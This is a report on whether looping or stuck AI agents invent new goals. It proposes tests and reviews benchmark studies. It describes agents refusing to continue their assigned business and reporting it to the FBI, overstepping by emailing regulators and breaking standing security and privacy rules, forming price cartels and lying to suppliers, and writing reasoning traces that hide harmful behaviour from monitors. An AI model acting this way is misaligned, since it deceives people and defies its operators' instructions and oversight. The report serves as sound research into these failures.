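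Psychiatry has the same problem with obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Misclassifying Ego-Syntonic Violence as Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2026) warns that the current definition of an obsession can cover violent thoughts that gratify a person as well as those that cause anxiety, because the diagnostic manual doesn't explicitly require the thoughts to conflict with what the person wants. Two psychiatrists could therefore agree on the diagnosis and both miss whether the thoughts gratify or distress the patient, which matters a great deal in court.

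The taxonomy can also put similar behaviour under different labels. Watson and Hessami cite another Auto-GPT agent, which was doing tax research and decided on its own to report its findings to the tax authorities. They list this under "Übermenschal ascendancy", a critical-risk disorder in which an AI discards human constraints as obsolete, although it looks like a self-invented goal. In the pilot, the options for a vignette about Claude Opus drafting unrequested emails to regulators included goal-genesis delirium but not Übermenschal ascendancy.

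### Four tests

A more informative approach would be to look for a specific aim and see what happens to it when conditions change. The four tests below are a synthesis proposed for this report, and nobody has validated them.

- **Content:** Does the trace name an aim that serves no instructed objective?
- **Steering:** Do later choices serve that aim?
- **Persistence:** Does the aim return after a restart or in fresh samples?
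- **Dependence:** Does the aim change when the instruction changes?

The content and steering criteria follow from the definition of a new goal, so a run that clearly meets both contains a new goal. The persistence and dependence criteria help show where the aim came from and whether it is likely to come back.

One test is whether the content of the reasoning includes a new goal. *The browser subagent has been getting stuck in an infinite reasoning loop*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, includes a trace from an agent that had to send a message on a web page. The agent considered clicking the send button, pressing Enter, running a script, and finding the button by its label or its number, and then went through the same options again. It also quoted its instruction, which allowed either clicking the button or pressing Enter. All of these were ways of sending the message, so the trace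 contains no new goal.

The same is true of some loops that repeat whole tasks. In *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a user reports asking a model to act as an advertiser for a nonprofit organisation. The model drew up a sensible plan, but then did the research or brainstorming step more than 20 times in a row. Both steps are normal parts of an advertising campaign.

**Steering.** A model can write about an aim and never act on it. Watson and Hessami illustrate goal-genesis delirium with Bing's chatbot, which in February 2023 invented missions such as stealing nuclear codes. They describe only what the chatbot wrote, so this example passes the content test but not the steering test. Agents with tools can provide better evidence because they have to decide which page to open or whom to email. The strongest evidence is a choice that helps the suspected aim but hurts the instructed objective.

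**Persistence.** A strange aim may appear in a single run by chance, so it helps to run the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually took at least 30 samples per question and divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest of four trains, and in 30 runs it books the right one 15 times and each of the others five times. By the Brier score, one of the measures Hägele and colleagues used, variance makes up two thirds of the error. If the agent instead books the same wrong train all 30 times, variance is zero and all of the error is bias. The agent might favour one railway company, but it might also be reading the wrong column of the fare table, so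 a consistent error isn't proof of a goal.

Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On science questions and programming tasks, this held even between long and short attempts at the same problem. Length alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is consistently pursuing a goal of its own. But they didn't measure loops, and they tested models from 2025.

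The fresh samples need some randomness. Under greedy decoding, a model given the same prompt should produce the same loop every time, so we learn little more from 30 runs than from one. Thirty runs can also miss a rare aim. An aim that appears in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of appearing in none of the 30. And an aim that doesn't appear again may still have influenced the model's output in the run where it did.

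An experimenter can test whether a model's aim was a response to its instructions by changing them. In the test behind the Claude Opus vignette, the model drafted emails about fictitious fraud in a drug trial after receiving instructions that included a broad request to act boldly. If the emails stop when the experimenter removes that request, the model was probably taking the request too far. If they continue, a new goal becomes more likely.

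Any change to a prompt can break a loop by accident, so the experimenter should also try a version with different wording but the same meaning. If the behaviour disappears in that version too, its disappearance is only weak evidence about what the behaviour was for.

### One task, four traces

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest train to York that leaves before noon. Three trains leave before noon: the 8:10 for £31, the 9:40 for £24 and the 11:20 for £38. To test for dependence, an experimenter later changes the instruction to "Book the 11:20, whatever it costs." The four traces that follow are invented.

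The agent could get stuck in a verbatim loop:

> The 9:40 costs £24. I'll book the 9:40. The 9:40 costs £24.

The only aim in this trace is to book the cheapest train, as the user asked. The agent makes no further choices that we could examine with the steering test. Given the new instruction, it might repeat a sentence about the 11:20 or stop looping, but neither result would be evidence of a new goal.

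It could also keep rechecking the fares:

> The 9:40 is still £24. Fares can change at any time, so I'll check once more before I book. It's still £24. It may have changed since then, so I'll check again.

Here the agent aims to make sure the fare is up to date, which the user never mentioned. But this aim serves the instructed objective and should disappear when price no longer matters. If the agent books the 11:20 immediately under the new instruction, the checking was a subgoal that it pursued for too long. Such a delay may still leave the user without a ticket.

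In another case, checking has become an end in itself:

> I've booked the 9:40 and the ticket can't be refunded. I'll keep checking the fare so that my record has no gaps. The train has left. I'll add tomorrow's fares as well.

A lower fare can no longer help this user, and the agent states a different purpose in its trace, which is to keep a complete record. Its later actions serve that purpose, which suggests a new goal. However, if the context already contains 20 fare checks, the model may be continuing the pattern and adding a plausible-sounding reason. The experimenter can test this by starting new agents with the ticket already booked and no earlier checks in the context. If many of them start keeping a record, and agents with the new instruction do so too, copying earlier checks no longer explains the behavior well.

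This trace would then contain both an action loop and a new goal. The pilot study's raters couldn't have recorded both, because they had to choose a single diagnosis. Repetition isn't evidence for or against a new goal, since a system can pursue a goal by doing the same thing many times.

The last trace contains no repetition:

> The 9:40 costs £24, which is unfair to passengers. I'll find out who sets the railway's fares and write to ask for lower ones. Then I'll start a petition.

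A petition won't lower the fare before noon, even if one could argue that lobbying serves the user's wish for a cheap ticket. If the agent then books the 9:40 and writes to nobody, the plan was an aside, but looking up the address and sending the letter would show that the plan steered its actions. It is strong evidence of a new goal if the campaign also appears in fresh samples and continues when the user has said that cost doesn't matter. If the campaign disappears once the word "cheapest" is removed, the agent was more likely taking a real instruction much too far, and clearer wording might prevent this.

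### Harder cases

**A misread instruction.** The agent might think the train has to arrive before noon and book the 8:10. Its choices are then steered by an aim the user never gave it, getting to York by noon. This aim may also be very persistent if the model reads the sentence the same way each time. Dependence is the most useful test here. If the experimenter writes "The train must leave before noon, and it can arrive at any time" and the agent switches to the 9:40, it had misunderstood the request. Someone who looked only at the first 30 runs could easily mistake the misunderstanding for a preference for early trains.

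**A subgoal that has displaced its objective.** Suppose the agent is still comparing fares at 11:19, and another comparison would make it miss the last train. An agent checking fares to book a ticket should stop and book. If it writes that it will miss the train and checks again anyway, the checking no longer serves the booking. Again, the experimenter should start fresh agents at 11:19, without the earlier checks, to rule out the possibility that the agent is copying them.

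Training could produce this kind of displacement. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help achieve it. They show in a simple mathematical example that even slight mixing can lead to severe misalignment. For instance, a developer might give an agent 1 point for a booking, which ends the task, and 0.01 points for each fare check, because checks usually help. An agent that checks 200 times and never books would earn 2 points.

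Whether a goal counts as new depends partly on whose objective we compare it with. One of the pilot's vignettes describes a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The boat circled three buoys indefinitely, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Watson and Hessami offered goal-genesis delirium as a possible diagnosis. But the program was pursuing the reward its designers had specified, so it didn't invent its goal. That reward was a bad substitute for what the designers wanted.

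**An agent might reinterpret its goal but keep the same name for it.** It might keep writing that it is looking for the "cheapest" train while coming to mean the lowest price per mile, or the lowest cost to society. Watson and Hessami list this separately as "terminal value rebinding" and also rate it a moderate risk. The content test will probably miss it because the instructed objective still appears in the trace. The steering test can catch it if the experimenter offers tickets that rank differently under the two meanings, such as a £24 direct train and a £26 train whose longer route makes it cheaper per mile. Watson and Hessami suggest monitoring a system for gradual changes in meaning. This may be particularly useful for semantic loops, since a model that keeps rephrasing its task has many chances to change it.

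The long run of "are" from Claude Opus 4.6 contained no aim and no argument, so the question of whether the model was reworking its old objective or forming a new one doesn't apply. Any classification of such cases needs a "not applicable" option. The pilot didn't have one, so every vignette had to receive one of the three diagnoses.

### How far a trace can be trusted

The main limit of these tests is that a trace may omit an aim that affects the agent's choices or include reasoning that has no effect on them.

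Researchers often look for omissions by putting a hint about the answer in the prompt. According to earlier work summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason with reinforcement learning acknowledge relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments, which are close to the dependence test. They change part of the situation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as its explanation implies. The paper describes traces that omitted important parts of a decision, and actions that nobody could have predicted from the trace. These individual examples don't show how common the problem is. Still, a clean trace wouldn't rule out the possibility that an agent favours one railway company while writing only about fares.

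The opposite error is to take every sentence in a trace at face value. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model's internal state indicated it had settled on an answer with when that answer appeared in the trace. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two often didn't match, most often because the model kept writing after it had settled. If the same happens in a loop, a sentence such as "I'll check once more" might not correspond to any real checking. However, the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the method measures only the point at which a model settles, which it can get wrong.

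*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model can't do the task well without them. This is encouraging for the lobbying case, because it's hard to find an official, write a letter and organise a petition without writing down some of the plan. A preference for one train over another needs no written steps, so it is easier to miss. Applying a single figure for trustworthiness to all models and tasks would be risky. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and that a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors.

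Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards can't replace these tests. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that the text of a trace influences the answer, but that models don't acknowledge this influence. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which models whose reasoning was monitored during training could write harmless-looking traces while behaving harmfully. If a developer penalised every mention of lobbying in the trace, the agent might learn to leave out the plan and still send the letter, which would make the content test nearly useless.

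*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence test whether they represent the model's decision process. For the lobbying trace, an experimenter could delete the sentences about unfair fares and the petition, then let the agent continue from there many times. If the letters stop, the written plan was contributing to them. If they continue at the same rate, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the prompt or the model's training.

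Users of commercial products often can't do this because they see only a summary of the reasoning, as seems to have happened with the Gemini 3 Flash loop. They have to guess a possible aim from the agent's actions, such as the pages it opened and the people it wrote to, and check whether the same actions recur in new runs and under different instructions.

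## Do stuck agents rework old objectives or form new ones?

In the reasoning loops that researchers have examined closely, stuck models rework their old objective rather than form a new one. OpenThinker-3 1.5B never got beyond the letters of its six words, and in the looping traces that Duan and colleagues drew as graphs, the reasoning kept returning to the same few groups of sentences.

But a model working on a contest problem can do almost nothing else. It can't send an email or spend money, so a new goal could show up only as a change of subject. Agents can take more kinds of actions, and a few experiments have followed them long enough to see what they do when they get stuck.

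### Coding agents that don't wait for results

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in existing software. Each model worked as an agent that could run commands, edit files and read the results. The researchers define "overthinking" as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback from its environment.

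"The Danger of Overthinking" describes three patterns in agents that overthink. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and changes very little. In premature disengagement, it ends the task without checking its work, because it is overconfident or predicts that it will fail. In rogue actions, it responds to a setback by issuing several actions at once, without waiting for the result of the first.

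To measure this, Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory, which is the record of an agent's actions, their results and any visible reasoning. The model scored each one from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more overthinking, without being told whether the repair had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's. The paper gives the total number of trajectories as 4,018 in some places and 3,908 in others.

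Models with higher average overthinking scores solved fewer problems. Each extra point on the score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. This correlation doesn't show that overthinking causes failure, because small models had higher overthinking scores than large ones from the same family and are also worse at programming.

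Comparing several attempts by the same model avoids that problem. OpenAI's o1 at low effort solved 21.0% of the tasks for $400. When the researchers ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3% for $800, and with three attempts it solved 30.3%. A single attempt at high effort solved 29.1% for $1,400. The score therefore helps pick out good attempts, perhaps partly because an agent that quits without testing its repair has probably done poor work.

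The Decoder's *Language models can overthink and get stuck in endless thought loops* presents the paper as a study of loops, which is only partly right. The score penalises endless discussion, but not repeated actions. In one example from the judge's instructions, an agent applies the same failed fix three times, gets the same error each time, and receives a score of 0, with the comment "Stuck in a loop is good." It scores 0 because it waited for feedback after every attempt, which is all the score requires. The link between scores and success is therefore not evidence about action loops.

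In the example of "rogue actions" that the judge received, an agent gets an indentation error, realises that it left something out of a command, calls the editor again and makes another edit before seeing the result. Although the term suggests an agent with plans of its own, both edits are attempts to repair the software. They contain no new goal, and there is no sign of one steering the agent's choices. The agent is pursuing the old objective impatiently. The persistence and dependence tests can't be applied here because there is no candidate goal to test.

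The interface also seems to affect how much an agent overthinks. When o1 used native function calling, a structured way of requesting one action at a time, its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. A hidden goal seems unlikely to explain behaviour that depends so much on how the agent submits its commands. But o1's reasoning wasn't visible, so the content test can only use its actions.

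### Running a vending machine

A task longer than a software repair gives an agent more chances to stray from its objective. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. An agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders products by email from simulated suppliers and directs a second agent that fills the machine. The main agent's context holds the latest 30,000 tokens, and it can save notes. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

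Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

The trouble usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. The supplier's email gave an arrival date, and on that morning the agent told its assistant to fill the machine. The products often arrived later in the day, so the assistant reported that they were missing. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, the agents went off in various directions:

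- In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for emergency contacts, wrote to executives who didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku believed that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to him every day, cut its deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50.
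- OpenAI's o3-mini tried to find someone who could sort out the delivery. It then began to write that it was moving on to the next day without actually calling the tool that did so, and made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that it had failed. Hundreds of messages later it begged for something to do and offered to look for cat videos or write a screenplay.

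The o3-mini run contains the longest loop of the four, and that loop is entirely about the assigned task. The model repeatedly wrote that it was taking the correct next step. The loop contains no new goal, and the model took no actions that could have served one.

Haiku's letters are harder to classify. Its demand for a refund began as a subgoal, because a refund would have helped the business. But Haiku kept sending letters while the machine made no money, even though checking the stock again would have shown that the products had arrived. The subgoal had displaced the objective it was meant to serve. Another Sonnet run is an easier case. The agent had failed to stock the machine but blamed the location for weak sales, and it started looking into permits for a new site. A better site would serve the instructed objective, so this was a subgoal based on a wrong diagnosis.

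Backlund and Petersson also tried removing the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. Sales didn't improve, and the model seemed to get stuck waiting for one day after another. It had money and tools, but it stayed in an action loop instead of starting a project of its own.

### Does a full context explain the failures?

A full context could make an agent forget what it was doing, but Backlund and Petersson found that the day a model's context filled up was only weakly correlated with the day it stopped selling, averaged over its runs (0.167 across nine models). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its context filled up.

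That figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, on average, but took 111 days to fill its context. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. This still isn't enough to support the explanation, because a correlation could arise simply if longer-lasting runs fill the context at a similar pace, and it doesn't explain Haiku's early failures. The timing in individual models is therefore better evidence than the overall correlation.

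GPT-4o mini did worse with a context of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000. The contents of the context may matter more than its length. If an agent's last 30,000 tokens consist of complaints and notices of closure, it may be more likely to write another complaint than to go back to selling drinks. Backlund and Petersson didn't try clearing a derailed agent's context, which would have tested this.

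### Newer models in the same business

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor to Vending-Bench that lasts a full simulated year and adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a competitive version called Arena, in which several agents each run a vending machine in the same market. The paper also notes that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed. The main source on how the agents behave is Andon Labs, the company that developed the benchmark.

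Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models had deceived others and sought power to end up with the most money. Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, but less often. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the later Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices. It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes similar behavior by GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a minimum price to its rivals in an Arena test and soon sold below it.

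These agents form cartels across repeated runs, although nobody asked them to. Forming a cartel is a subgoal, because it raises profits, as the agents were instructed to do. The agents also weren't stuck. Their behaviour suggests that harm isn't a reliable sign of a new goal. Outside simulations, agents have done real harm while pursuing an assigned test score, so keeping its original goal doesn't make an agent safe.

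### When an agent drifts from its goal

In experiments on goal drift, researchers give an agent one goal, expose it to a competing one, and measure how far its behaviour shifts. An agent can drift without being in a loop, but in some of these experiments it first repeats one kind of action for a long time.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's standing instructions, given in its system prompt, were either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The stocks fell into two groups, so buying for one goal meant neglecting the other. The main drift score is the share of the budget spent on stocks that fit the assigned goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. If an agent puts 80% into low-emission stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. If the share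 is higher in the test run, the agent scores 0.

In one test, agents received news articles and stakeholder emails arguing for a competing goal over 30 simulated quarters. Agents told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The scores fell sharply when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal". Much of the drift depended on how firmly the instruction was worded, so it looks more like a response to mixed signals than a settled aim.

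A second test more closely resembles a stuck agent's situation. The agent had to pursue profits for up to 64 quarters and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, but under the hardest conditions it failed to sell some of the old stocks. The other agents were also worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

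Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the context. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's responses with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of these sentences. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, as they do in a loop. Arike and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

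An agent that keeps buying profitable stocks after the temporary phase ends passes most of the tests for a goal. Its purchases serve the aim, the behaviour recurs across 20 random variations of the simulation, and GPT-4o mini usually named a goal close to profit when the researchers asked what it was pursuing. But the researchers had given the agent this goal earlier, so it was reworking an old objective, even though that objective had expired.

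Later models resist direct pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*, and all of them held to the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations. When the models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In the hardest version, which combined a long temporary phase with a handover, only GPT-5.1 consistently made a full recovery.

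Many of the others recognised the right goal and bought the right stocks with new money, but kept the old ones. The content test and the steering test give different results in these cases. The stated goal doesn't reveal the drift, while the portfolio alone might suggest that the agent was still pursuing the old goal, even though its new purchases served the right one. The simpler explanation is that these agents had not finished changing course. Drift was also much weaker when Menon and colleagues moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort patients into a queue.

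The original experiment also used distracting questions from colleagues. Menon et al. left these out because, in preliminary tests, the questions often led to long loops of responses and added little to goal drift. They give no figures, and some of these loops may have been ordinary exchanges of messages. Still, the agents got caught up in something other than their task and mostly kept their goal.

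### Values that compete with instructions

In the fund experiments, the competing goal always came from the experimenters. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) used a design that gives more weight to what an agent has learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, coding agents completed twelve tasks in a row while following a standing rule. One rule favoured speed over security by requiring the agent to rely on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. The researchers also planted comments in the code with arguments for repeating the check.

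GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When a second model checked only for deliberate violations, the rate also rose from 0% to 100%. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini rarely broke the rule. It was much more likely to break a rule against anonymising user data than one requiring it. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, exported personal data when prompted by comments, despite a rule to protect privacy.

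This is stronger evidence that an agent can act on an aim it didn't take from its instructions. The agent's choices go against the rule, and the pattern recurs across ten runs. The results of the dependence test are mixed. The agent pursues the aim despite an explicit instruction against it, but usually only after the comments appear. For example, GPT-5 mini almost never broke the rule against anonymising data until the comments appeared, and then broke it nearly every time.

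Whether the aim counts as new is debatable. Some of the comments claimed the authority of auditors or lawyers, so an agent could reasonably think that the company wanted it to put security first. In that case, it was resolving a conflict between two instructions. Alternatively, training may have given the model a preference for security, which the comments activated. Either way, the aim existed before the run began. The agent was also making normal progress through its tasks, so Saebo and colleagues provide evidence that aims from outside the instructions can take over, but not that getting stuck creates them.

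### Agents with no task

If agents tend to invent goals, this should be easiest to see when they have nothing to do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models three times each with no assigned task. Each agent worked in ten cycles, and its closing note from one cycle became the start of the next. It could store memories and write to a human operator, but it couldn't act on anything else.

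All 18 runs developed a theme. In seven, the agent took on a project and worked on it over several cycles. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 read about ant colonies, devised an algorithm in which some scent trails repel ants, wrote a program to test it, and then looked for bugs in the program. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, incorrectly predicted its next action. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophical reflections on its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

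These aims easily pass three of the tests. The agents stated them, acted on them for several cycles, and often returned to the same kind of aim in a new run. The recurrence is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Szeider used temperatures of 0.2 or below, which make similar runs more likely. But the runs weren't just copies of each other, since Grok 4 produced all three patterns at a temperature of zero.

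The agents' goals may depend on their prompt. It described them as having no external task and existing for "continuous exploration", and it required them to choose proactively what to explore. An agent that picks a topic and pursues it is therefore following instructions. *OpenLife* (2026) describes how much such wording can matter. Its six agents ran continuously and could send messages at any time. The default prompt described them as personal assistants, included the line "You have no independent goals", and required them to stay silent when idle. They started little on their own. After the researchers changed the set-up, unprompted messages came to dominate. Several things changed during the project, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

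Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text and does not claim that the agents are self-aware. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running beyond its session. The agents also repeated themselves surprisingly little. In ten cycles, the software rarely had to warn them that their reflections were too similar. These agents invented aims while they were free to move from one idea to the next, whereas GPT-4o mini invented none while it was stuck on its vending machine task.

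### A new goal in a failed business?

The best candidate for a new goal in a stuck agent is the Claude 3.5 Sonnet run in which the agent reported fees to the FBI. It then received an automatic message to continue its mission. It refused, replying that the business was dead and that this was "now solely a law enforcement matter", and refused again when the message was repeated. It still had $476 and working tools, so refusing to trade went against its instructed objective.

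One reply, that the agent was pursuing a subgoal all along, is convincing for the first half of the run but less so after the refusal. An owner who believes that someone is stealing from the company's account has a good reason to report it, and the money would count towards the agent's score. The agent's belief was false, but that doesn't make its goal new. After the refusal, the agent no longer presented the report as a way to rescue the business, and it ruled out ever trading again.

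Another reply is that the agent was playing a role. Its context was full of urgent notices and legal complaints, and the most likely continuation was more of the same. The style of its later messages supports this, since they imitate entries in a crime database, and in one the agent declares that the laws of physics make the business impossible. But an aim that comes from role-play can still affect what an agent does. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, began to narrate itself as a listless character in a story, who checked its inbox and noticed the date on an email. The agent then had its machine restocked and made some sales. Playing a role may have helped the agent return to its task, so it could presumably also lead an agent to abandon one.

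The strongest evidence against a lasting new goal is the lack of persistence. The same misunderstanding about deliveries derailed several models, but the results included a criminal complaint, a demand for a refund, and an offer to search for cat videos. In two failed runs of the same Sonnet model, the agent turned to the FBI in one and the permit office in the other. A goal that a model tends to form when it gets stuck should appear more consistently. Even within the FBI run, the aim faded. The agent was soon replying only that no response was possible, and its final message was empty.

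By the definition used so far, this agent probably did have a new goal for a while, since it gave up the business to pursue a case that no longer served the business. The old goal led to the new one through a wrong belief about a delivery and repeated attempts to put things right. There is only one run of this kind, nobody restarted it from an earlier point to see whether it would happen again, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old.
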